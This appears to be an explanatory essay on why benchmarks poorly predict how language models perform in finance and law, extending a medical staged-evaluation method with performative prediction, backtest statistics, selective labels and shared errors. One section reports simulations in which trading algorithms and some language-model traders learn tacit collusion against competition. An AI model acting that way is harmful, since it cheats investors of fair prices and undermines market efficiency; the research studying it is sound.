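# Testing language models for finance and law when decisions cannot be tried in isolation

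## Assumption-testing and staged evaluation as developed for medicine

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions or draft documents on request. People use them to research case law, summarise contracts, screen investments and ask what to do with their savings. A firm usually wants to see test results before relying on a model for such work, and the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers used to score the model. A benchmark costs little to run and makes it easy to compare two models, but it does not measure whether the people who use the model make better decisions.

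Medical researchers have studied that difference closely, helped by their field's habit of running randomised trials. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and New York University, developed a general method from such trials in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. They argue that benchmarks are necessary but cannot by themselves predict how a model will perform in use. Every benchmark makes assumptions about who will use the model and how, and designers rarely write them down. The method sorts those assumptions by the data needed to check them, then tests them in order, starting with those that take the fewest resources to check.

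### Splitting the gap

The evaluation-deployment gap is the difference between how a model scores in testing and how well things go when people use it. Raman and colleagues write R_B(f) for the performance of a model f on the benchmark and R_D(f) for its performance in deployment, both under the same loss function (a rule for scoring mistakes). They then break the gap into parts:

R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Σ Γ_a

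Each a is one assumption built into the benchmark, and Γ_a is the part of the gap that appears when that assumption stops holding. If R is an error rate, a model that errs on 5% of benchmark questions and 66% of real cases has a gap of 61 points, and the Γ terms must add up to 61. If every assumption holds, each term is close to zero and the benchmark score is a fair forecast. The authors offer the equation as an approximation, despite the equals sign, because the size of each term depends on which assumptions the analyst relaxes first. The equation is meant to rank the assumptions so that testing can focus on the ones that matter.

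A task assumption is a belief that the test's questions and conversations resemble those in real use. Evaluators can check it with conversation data alone, by testing whether prompts and responses from the benchmark and from real use could have come from the same distribution (the hypothesis P_B = P_D in the paper's notation). An outcome assumption is a belief that the test's score tracks what happens in the world. Checking it requires data on what people did after the conversation or what happened to them, which no number of transcripts can provide.

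The paper names two task assumptions. The first is about who writes the questions, since doctors and patients describe the same illness differently. The second is about whether the model is asked a single question or has a conversation.

It also names two outcome assumptions. Decision mediation means that a person makes the final decision and may ignore, misread or over-trust the model, whereas a benchmark treats the model's answer as the decision. A proxy outcome is a measure used in place of the result that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The paper's example of a misleading proxy comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), in which health workers were given a model to consult. Academic reviewers preferred the treatment plans the workers wrote with its help, but on-site physicians who saw the same patients found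 little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

The paper acknowledges that the two categories are ends of a spectrum, and that some outcomes take so long to appear that a proxy is unavoidable. It also says that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples from real use, but a hypothesis test on a handful of conversations will rarely reject an assumption. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence, though the paper does say that passing is necessary but not sufficient.

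### The trial behind the worked example

Most of the paper's numbers come from one experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of illness at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

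The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group had GPT-4o to talk to, another had Llama 3, and a third had Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People working with those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

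In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. When two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

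Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They first used questions from a medical licensing benchmark, matched to the scenarios, but model scores above 80% sometimes went with user scores below 20%. Replacing the participants with a second language model acting as the patient did not reveal the problem either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on each scenario showed no relationship to those of the real people.

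### From 95% to 34%

Raman and colleagues re-analysed the trial's data to explain the 61-point gap. The model scored 95% on complete questions written by doctors. With single questions written by the participants, the score fell to 83%, a loss of 12 points that they attribute to the query distribution. With full conversations it fell another 19 points, to 64%. The conclusions participants drew from the model's answers scored 34%, which accounts for the remaining 30 points. By this breakdown, task assumptions explain 31 points and outcome assumptions 30, and the researchers infer that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

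That inference depends on the last 30 points, which were found by subtraction rather than measured directly, so they include everything the earlier steps missed. They cover people who dismissed a correct suggestion, people who chose the wrong one from a list, and any noise or mismatch in the scoring. The paper attributes the 30 points to outcome assumptions in general. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language account for the website AIhub, attributes all 30 to decision mediation, which is a stronger claim on the same evidence. The 64% is also somewhat uncertain. Bean's team counted how often each model mentioned a relevant condition during the conversations, and the rates ranged from 65.7% to 73.2%, averaging about 69%. Starting from that average, the split would be nearer 26 and 35 points.

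The order of the steps matters more. The paper notes that the two task assumptions sum to 31 points whichever of them comes first, but this holds only if both come before the outcome assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that people turn a correct suggestion into a correct conclusion at a constant rate, which the trial's figures imply is about 53% (34 out of 64). If decision mediation is relaxed first, the score falls 45 points, from 95% to about 50%, and the two task assumptions together account for only 16 points. Their share of the total drop is then about a quarter instead of about half. On this assumption, a developer who fixed every task problem would raise users' score from 34% to 50%, not to the 65% that the published split might suggest.

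The trial is a limited example, partly because its participants were not ill, so the "deployment" end of the gap is a laboratory experiment with paid volunteers. The 61-point gap is also only for naming a condition. On choosing what to do, which is closer to a decision, the models scored 56.3% alone and their users about 44%, a gap of about 12 points. The authors present the decomposition as an illustration and state that its numbers need not generalise.

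### BenchmarkCards and the five stages

A BenchmarkCard is a short document in which a benchmark's designers state the assumptions built into it. The designers fill it in once, with facts about their own test. Anyone thinking of using a model then adds a column on whether each assumption holds in their setting. This is the card that Raman and colleagues drew up for the Bean scenarios, in abbreviated form:

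| Question | Kind | Designers' answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Experienced physicians | No, patients write their own |
| Do examples contain all the information needed? | Task | Yes | Partly, patients omit or misreport things |
| One question or a conversation? | Task | One question | No, people go back and forth |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the user decides |
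| What does the score measure? | Outcome | How often the model is right | No, results depend on what users take up |

Similar documents already exist for models (Model Cards) and for datasets. The new card describes the test, so one card can serve every model that takes it. If no benchmark matches the intended use, the second column shows this. Another completed card covers a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, in which models that did well on licensing exams did up to 15% worse on records of real hospital patients. The cards are only a proposal so far, and by the paper's own account their effect on deployment is unknown.

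Staged evaluation puts the cards to work. It has five stages:

1. **Compare.** Run a benchmark, then read its card against the intended use and list the differences.
2. **Collect task data.** Gather a modest sample of real interactions, for instance questions in patients' own words. The sample is there to diagnose the problem, so it need not be as large as a benchmark.
3. **Test the task assumptions.** Measure how far performance drops under realistic conditions. Where the drop is large, improve the model, perhaps with more targeted data, and test again. Move on once the remaining drops are small.
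4. **Rank the outcome assumptions.** Use expert knowledge and published studies to decide which could do most damage. Those that could matter a great deal and lack evidence go forward for testing.
5. **Test the outcome assumptions.** Run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important ones. If an assumption fails, change the model or the evaluation, and deploy only when the remaining gap is small.

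The AIhub version has four stages because it combines the ranking with the final test. Both versions follow the logic of drug trials, where cheap studies come first and large ones follow only if the early results justify them. If the last stage shows that a proxy is misleading, practitioners can measure the real outcome or look for a better proxy. They can also change the setting until a failed assumption holds, for example by using reminders to make patients more likely to follow good advice.

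The method lets practitioners decide for themselves when a gap is "small", and the paper offers no threshold or rule for choosing one. This may be tolerable for a hospital with an ethics board, but a firm with a product to launch has an obvious reason to choose a lenient threshold.

### What newer trials have found

The largest test against a real outcome was a trial in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers (mid-level practitioners) to work with or without a model built into the patient record, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers rated the assisted officers' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician,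 the odds ratio was 0.77 in the model's favour, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. According to one estimate cited in the paper, detecting modest differences in rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

The Kenyan data also provide direct evidence on decision mediation. A panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The panel thought the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6%. In the World Bank's edition of *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), health workers followed recommendations that matched the physician's decision only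 slightly more often than those that did not. Ignoring advice would do little harm if people ignored mainly the bad advice, but this result suggests they do not.

Other trials have favoured the models, mostly on measures of process. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomised 2,069 people at two Chinese medical centres. When patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, consultations were 28.7% shorter, and both patients and specialists rated communication or coordination as better. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial offered to 5,960 American adults, users of a structured assistant felt ready for their appointment more often than users of a plain chatbot. Shorter visits may be valuable in themselves, but neither result establishes that anyone's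 health improved, and after the Kenyan trial it would be rash to assume so.

How much a model helps seems to depend a good deal on who uses it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge the reply, which Bean's participants often could not. But trained users can still be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, and 35% of the time if it had one.

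### Whether better models will close the gap

Raman and colleagues argue that high-stakes fields need proper evaluation however capable the model is. They are responding to the objection that the problem will fade as models improve, a natural one given that Bean's trial used models from 2024, which newer models have long since overtaken. They add that current tests are too far from reality to guarantee safe use, and that their method lets practitioners move towards clinical conditions step by step.

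This is a good reason to keep testing, but it does not show that the gap will persist, and some evidence favours the objectors. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,917 Fitbit users among five versions of a symptom checker. Versions that interviewed the user before offering a diagnosis were on average 27.57% more accurate than one that let the user lead. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. A model that asks for the missing symptom avoids much of what went wrong in Bean's conversations. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of newer models, reported that 88.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to respiratory scenarios gave exact or acceptable advice on urgency.

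Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) attributes this result to the exam format, which forced a multiple-choice answer and barred the model from asking clarifying questions. If this explanation is right, the test's task assumption failed, with the opposite effect to the failure in Bean's study.

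So better models will probably shrink the task side of the gap, but their effect on the outcome side is much less clear. Breda and colleagues scored the model's diagnosis and did not measure what users then decided. A more accurate model gives less bad advice, but the physicians' experience with citations suggests that people will find the remaining errors harder to resist. Greater accuracy also doesn't help when a clinician disregards the alert. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users or only widen the gap between benchmark results and results with real users.

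### Finance, law and two meanings of "sandbox"

Raman and colleagues discuss finance and law in one four-sentence paragraph. They write that many of their ideas apply wherever deployment is costly and detached from evaluation, and that it would be interesting to see what modifications the two fields need. They call the fields similar to medicine because decisions "cannot be sandboxed and necessarily interact with real people or markets", and conclude that similar frameworks are necessary. They cite one survey for each field, but list no assumptions particular to either, examine no financial or legal benchmark, and do not modify the five stages.

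Software engineers and financial regulators use the word "sandbox" for nearly opposite things. In the paper's sense, a sandbox is an isolated test environment in which a model's actions have no effect outside. Its standard example is coding, where a model writes a program, the program runs on a sealed machine, and the result is a reasonable guide to how it would run elsewhere. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial with real customers, under limits that a regulator sets, and those customers can lose money. A financial product can therefore be in a regulatory sandbox precisely because isolated tests could not show enough about it.

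Even in the engineer's sense, isolation is a matter of degree. The paper argues that healthcare evaluation cannot be sandboxed because it relies on patient behaviour, but Bean's trial was a partial sandbox. It tested how real people behaved without involving real illness, and it still exposed failures that the exam questions had missed. Legal and financial tasks also vary in how much of the real setting a test can safely leave out. If a lawyer has a model draft a memo, reads it and throws it away, the test misses only what a client or colleague would have done with it. Filing the memo with a court puts it on the record, where the other side answers it and a judge may rely on it, and a later correction does not recover the time and money already spent. A trade is even harder to undo. Once it executes, somebody else holds the other side, the order may have moved the price, and reversing it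 means making a second trade at the current price.

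## Why gaps between testing and use are costly in finance and law

Staged evaluation assumes that the conditions of use stay the same while the evaluator samples them, that results arrive within the length of a trial, and that conversations are easier to collect than outcomes. These assumptions hold often enough in medicine for the method to be useful. They hold less often in finance and law, where an evaluator can take a model through every stage and still misjudge it.

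### Markets and opponents respond

When a fund buys a share because a model forecasts a rise, the purchase pushes up the price and leaves less of the forecast gain for the next buyer. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Its opening example is a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

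Statistical learning normally treats cases as draws from one fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a map D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use. Each model then has its own distribution of cases and outcomes, the one that arises when people act on that model's predictions. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk,

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)]

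which is the average loss ℓ over cases Z from the distribution that the model itself brings about.

In a small example adapted from one of theirs, shares with a certain feature have risen 70% of the time, and a model has learned to forecast a 70% chance, which matches the past data perfectly. Once investors trade on the forecast, the true chance falls below 70% by a fifth of a point for every point the forecast exceeds 50%. The forecast is 20 points above 50%, so the true chance drops to 66%. The developer retrains the model, which now forecasts 66%. Investors trade a little less keenly, and the true chance recovers to 66.8%. After several more rounds, the forecast and the true chance both settle at about 66.7%.

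Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches one if the loss function is well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and the distribution does not shift too sharply when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, which is optimistic for a market, where the result also depends on what competitors are running.

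If outcomes react to the model, they undermine the clinical method's central comparison, the test of whether P_B = P_D. The deployment distribution P_D then does not exist until somebody deploys the model, and it changes again with the next model or with wider use of the same one. Prices and conversations from before the launch reflect whatever people were using then. A randomised trial has a related problem called interference, in which one firm's use of a model changes other firms' results, including those in the comparison group.

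Trading returns seem to fall substantially between testing and use. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 variables that academics had shown to predict share returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less outside the original sample period and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that data mining could explain and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who had read the research.

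For language models, the evidence is more suggestive than firm. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had GPT-4 label news headlines as good or bad for a company, then simulated buying the good and selling the bad. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024, while use of such models grew rapidly. But GPT-4's knowledge stopped in September 2021, so outdated knowledge could also explain the decline. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) partly rules this out. It retrained a forecasting model every week on the latest 12 months of data and still found that the model's edge declined from early 2023 to early 2025. However, the edge did not drop suddenly when that model was publicly released, as it might have if other users of the model were causing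 the decline.

In law, the response comes from opposing counsel, whose job is to find the weak point. A benchmark grades a brief against a fixed rubric, but opposing counsel looks for authority the brief fails to address and builds the reply around it. If many firms draft with the same model, their opponents can learn what it habitually omits. This is an argument from how litigation works, not a measured effect.

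Medicine has a mild form of performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the purpose of predicting a medical condition is often to prevent it, so acting on a good prediction can make it false. But treating one patient rarely makes the next patient's illness harder to diagnose, and no opposing party benefits from a wrong diagnosis.

### Results come late and noisy

The Sharpe ratio also determines how long a trading test has to run. It is a strategy's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. The t-statistic, the usual measure of whether an average differs from zero by more than chance, is the same quantity multiplied by the square root of the number of observations, as Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, set out. With an annual Sharpe ratio this gives

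t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as evidence of a real effect. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is respectable for long-term investing, therefore needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years of returns to reach that threshold. Recording returns daily instead of yearly does not shorten this, because collecting n times as many observations over the same period divides the ratio per observation by √n, which leaves t unchanged.

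Even after 16 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 will have a t of 2 on average, so about half of all such strategies will still fall short. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect (a test with 80% power) needs about 31 years. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring power among five common errors. Another is assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, as the simple formula does.

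Fast strategies are easier to test. The GPT-4 news strategy had a ratio of 2.97 over its whole sample, before trading costs, and a strategy with that ratio reaches a t-statistic of 2 in less than six months. But the formula also shows that the year-by-year decline is weak evidence, because the standard error is about 2 for a ratio estimated over one quarter and about 1.5 over five months. The fall from 6.54 to 1.22 is only just larger than chance could easily produce, even though it compares the highest and lowest values in the series.

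The two problems make each other worse, because a strategy may stop working before anyone can show that it works. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) model the half-life of a trading signal as ln 2 / (θ + δ). Here θ is the signal's natural rate of decay, and δ is the extra decay caused by AI traders chasing the same signal. With their preferred settings, the half-life is 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. This figure comes from a calibrated simulation and could be far off, but if it were right, a signal would lose more than 99.9% of its strength during a 16-year test.

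Searching makes matters worse again. Harvey and Liu give the chance that the best of N worthless and independent strategies looks as good as the one observed:

p_M = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A single worthless strategy has a 5% chance of reaching p = 0.05 by luck, but the best of ten has a 40% chance. In one worked example, 20 years of monthly returns with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 appear highly significant (p = 0.0008). If the strategy was the best of 200, the ratio should be cut to 0.32. A developer who tries 200 prompts on the same price history is doing much the same thing, though similar prompts count as fewer than 200 independent attempts. Old records also create a problem specific to language models, look-ahead leakage, in which the training data already contain what happened next.

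Many medical outcomes are also slow and noisy, but researchers can usually enrol more patients. Traders cannot add more markets, and running the same strategy in a thousand accounts only repeats one result. Law is in between, because a firm can collect many contracts at once but may wait years for a dispute to show whether a clause works.

### Results nobody sees

A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a benchmark made from the bank's records therefore measures error only among the people the bank approved.

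*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that there is no useful limit on how misleading a lender's results can be when it sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay. One in ten has a feature with the value +1, and the rest have −1. The lender multiplies the feature by a weight, which cannot be negative, and accepts anyone who scores zero or more. With any positive weight, it accepts only the one in ten, sees them all repay, and raises the weight to its maximum when it retrains the model. Its records show no bad loans, but if it had seen every applicant's results, it would have set the weight to zero and accepted everyone. The example does not depend on applicants reacting to the model.

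Lenders have long estimated how refused applicants would have repaid through "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as imputing the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from the known ones. This works if refused applicants behave like accepted ones with similar files, which the lender cannot check from the files. Valdrighi and colleagues instead put a range on each refused applicant's chance of repaying and train the model for the worst case within it. Their error bound grows with the share of people refused and the width of the range, so its usefulness depends on what the lender already knows. If a lender refuses 30% of applicants, sees 5% of the rest default, and knows nothing about those it refused, the default rate had it accepted everyone could be anything from 3.5% to 33.5%.

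The clinical method assumes that outcome data are expensive but obtainable. Medicine is little better off than banking on selective labels, since a hospital learns the final diagnosis only for patients whom somebody decided to test. But medical researchers can pay to examine everyone in a sample, as Abaluck and colleagues did when they had physicians see the same patients as the health workers. A bank could likewise lend to a random sample of the people it would have refused, but some of them would default and be worse off for having had the loan. In law, nobody can order the parties to a settled lawsuit to go to trial just to show researchers who would have won. The cases that reach judgment are a poor guide to the ones that settle, because the parties choose which to fight.

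In law, there is the further difficulty that the right answer may be in dispute. The doctors who wrote Bean's scenarios might have been wrong about what to do, but the imaginary patient either had a bleed around the brain or did not. An unsettled question of law may have no such fact behind it until a court decides, and a higher court can then decide otherwise. A loss function has to define what counts as a mistake, which is easy for a filing deadline. For the prospects of a novel argument, the best available answer key is a range of expert opinion, and a model that disagrees with the majority may be wrong or may be right before most experts agree.

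### Errors that many firms share

Ten thousand decisions sound like ample evidence, and they would be if the errors were independent. Suppose instead that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and n decisions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, n_eff is about 99. Collecting more decisions barely helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100. This value of ρ is only illustrative, and a firm would struggle to estimate the true one from a single period. Ten thousand loans made in one good year were all made under similar economic conditions, so they are little help in predicting how the same model will choose in a recession.

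Medical statisticians know this formula well. The Kenyan trial had thousands of patients but only about a hundred clinicians. Because patients of the same clinician resemble each other, researchers often run cluster trials, in which they randomise and analyse whole groups. They can recover the information lost to this resemblance by adding more clinics. But when every firm in a market runs the same model, the whole market is one cluster, and researchers have no others to add.

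Shared errors also change the size of the loss. In the example above, the total loss varies about ten times as much as it would with independent errors. Medicine has this problem too, since a chatbot that misunderstands a drug could harm patients in many hospitals at once. But in a market, unlike in medicine, one person's error can also make another's worse. If a hundred funds sell the same share on the same mistaken signal, each sale lowers the price at which the others sell.

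*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that markets can set sensible prices even when many traders are naive, provided that their errors are independent and cancel out. Traders who run the same underlying model may all make the same error. Meng and Chen cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large sell order in share-index futures set off automated selling that erased about $1 trillion of market value within minutes. Those algorithms were simple by current standards, so the episode shows that correlated automated trading can be dangerous but does not establish whether language models make it more likely.

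### Trading algorithms that learn not to compete

Some failures appear only when several copies of a model interact. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with a few informed traders who know what an asset is worth, "noise" traders who buy and sell at random, other investors who ignore information about the asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price from the total orders. An informed trader who orders more moves the price against all the informed traders, so as a group they earn most by ordering less. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a similar market and report that, under standard settings, two competing traders each order 0.71 units per unit of value. In a cartel, they would each order 0.53 and earn an eighth more.

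The informed traders in Dou and colleagues' simulation were reinforcement-learning programs, which try actions and repeat the profitable ones. Although they could not communicate, they came to earn more than competition would allow, and prices became less informative. This happened in two ways. Where random trading was light and prices were relatively inefficient, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to respond to a large price movement with a burst of aggressive trading. The burst cut everyone's profits, which made it unprofitable for any program to abandon the cautious strategy. Under other conditions, the programs learned badly. A program would try a large order, lose money because the random trades happened to go against it, and never place a large order again. Because all the programs gave up large orders, they all profited.

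The assumptions are strong. Every trader used the same simple algorithm (Q-learning) with the same settings and remembered only the previous period, and the authors describe the exercise as a qualitative proof of concept. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because, by the authors' own account, the behavior involves no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the word is fair. Investors who trade at the worse price lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called, but its cause matters to anyone trying to stop it.

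Tran and Yu therefore tested for the cause. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for one period, and compared how its rival behaved in the copy and the original. When Q-learning programs set prices for goods, the rival responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and deviating lost money. In the trading market, the rival did not react and deviating was profitable, which fits the bad-learning explanation. Language models given only instructions, with no further training, rarely punished a rival for deviating, and only one of nine did so in the pricing game. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

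Other work also suggests caution. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more advanced learning algorithm could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, but its punishments made cheating unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. All the simulations had two identical firms and perfectly predictable demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of language-model traders settle on the competitive price less reliably than markets of people do, so a high price may simply be a result of incompetence. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) acknowledges that most of the evidence on market conduct comes from simulations.

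There is good reason to test language models in groups, even though there is little reason to believe that they are running cartels in live markets now. The clinical method examines one model with one user, and none of its stages would test how two copies interact. Medicine rarely needs such a test because hospitals' diagnostic tools do not bid against each other.

### Acts that are hard to undo

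A lawyer who spots invented citations in a draft can delete them, but a claim filed after the legal time limit may be lost however strong it was. A final judgment usually prevents the losing party from bringing the same claim again. Once a trade has settled, the cash and the securities belong to other people.

The clinical method relies on being able to change the model and test again when an assumption fails. That is reasonable as long as the failure did tolerable harm. Medicine faces harm that is even less reversible than a court judgment, because patients can die. It manages this risk by monitoring trials as they run and stopping them early if patients are being harmed. A fund can do the same with a trading model. This is harder in litigation, where the damage may come to light long after the last filing.

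When errors are irreversible, evaluators also need more evidence than the modest samples that Raman and colleagues recommend for diagnosing problems. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than one deadline in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent cases with no misses. If the errors are correlated, she needs more, and with a correlation of ρ = 0.01 no number of cases would be enough. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has an excellent average score, which hides the harm to clients in the remaining 0.1% of cases.

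### Professional duties as limits on testing

Lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, and many financial advisers have similar duties. A lawyer who believes a model improves her work cannot easily withhold it from half her clients to run a comparison, and a lawyer who doubts the model has even less justification for trying it on clients. Lenders face rules on equal treatment, so a lender that randomly offered similar applicants different terms would have to explain this to a regulator and to the applicants, even if the experiment was scientifically sound.

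Doctors face the same conflict and have had longer to work out an answer. They justify randomising patients when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, ask for consent, and submit the plan to an ethics committee. A law firm could in principle do the same, since there is surely similar uncertainty about many legal tools. But while a patient who gets the worse treatment in a study bears the harm herself, a weaker brief in litigation benefits an opponent who never agreed to take part.

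Confidentiality is a bigger problem for the order of the stages. The clinical stages start with conversations because these are easier to collect than outcomes, but in much of finance and law outcomes are easier to collect. Share prices are public within seconds, and courts publish many of their judgments. Outsiders may not see what a client told her lawyer or an investor told her adviser, and a firm that hands over transcripts risks breaching its duty of confidentiality or losing the legal privilege that protects them. A small sample inside one firm is still feasible, but pooling samples across firms, which would show whether they share errors, is much harder.

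### How much existing safeguards contain

Gaps between testing and use arguably matter less than they seem, because finance and law have dealt with bad decisions for centuries and have built institutions to limit the harm from them. Appeal courts correct errors. Clients can sue for malpractice, which gives lawyers a strong reason to check a model's work. Banks hold capital against losses, and trading firms cap the size of orders and how much any strategy can lose in a day.

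Trade limits are probably the strongest argument for live testing in finance. A firm can try a model with $10,000 of its own money and know roughly the worst that can happen. A hospital cannot shrink a treatment error in the same way, so in this respect live testing is easier in finance than in medicine. But a $10,000 order hardly moves the price, so a successful trial at that size does not show how the market would respond to a $100 million order.

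The legal safeguards depend on somebody noticing the mistake. An appeal takes money and time, appeal courts are generally reluctant to revisit findings of fact, and a case that settled on bad advice never reaches them. A client who sues for malpractice usually has to show that she would have done better with competent advice, a result nobody observed. These remedies work much better against a visible mistake in a single case than against a small error repeated across thousands of settlements.

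Capital is better suited to shared errors, since banks hold it to survive a year in which many loans fail together. It protects the bank and its depositors but does not help creditworthy people whom a model wrongly refused.

Bank supervisors have already considered several of these problems. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US agencies, advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real results and to have independent experts challenge the model. If a bank must use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use. It also tells banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on common data or assumptions, though a bank cannot do that for its competitors' models. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. It leaves each bank to determine, through its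 own risk-management practices, what controls a language model needs.

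## Fixed-question benchmarks and audits

A bank or law firm that must choose its own controls usually starts with the cheapest evidence, a benchmark or an audit. A benchmark needs an answer key or a rubric, which is a list of points that experts expect a good answer to contain. An audit can work without either, because the auditor changes one detail of the input and measures how much the model's answer changes. This is useful where experts disagree about the right answer. Both methods test task assumptions without involving a client.

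### Legal questions with all the facts supplied

LegalBench, which Guha and colleagues released in 2023, contains 162 short tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. Each task supplies the text the model needs and usually has one right answer. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard for October 2026, the best model scored 88.56%, and the next 28 were within four points of it. A Gemini model from March 2025 scored 84.32%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a gain of about four points suggests that scores are close to the highest the test allows, perhaps because some of the remaining answers are disputable. A firm can still use LegalBench to rule out a poor model, but not to choose between good ones.

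In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford-led team, Magesh, Surani and colleagues, ran a test closer to legal practice. They put about 200 research questions to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools that search a legal database before answering. Each tool gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time.

That study had no human lawyers for comparison. In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests models, compared legal tools with independent lawyers on seven tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the tool Harvey came top. A second round in October 2025 used 200 research questions, written with help from US law firms. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40%, and clarity and readiness to share for 10%. According to Lawyers Weekly's *AI outperforms lawyers in legal research, new study reveals*, the AI products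 averaged 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

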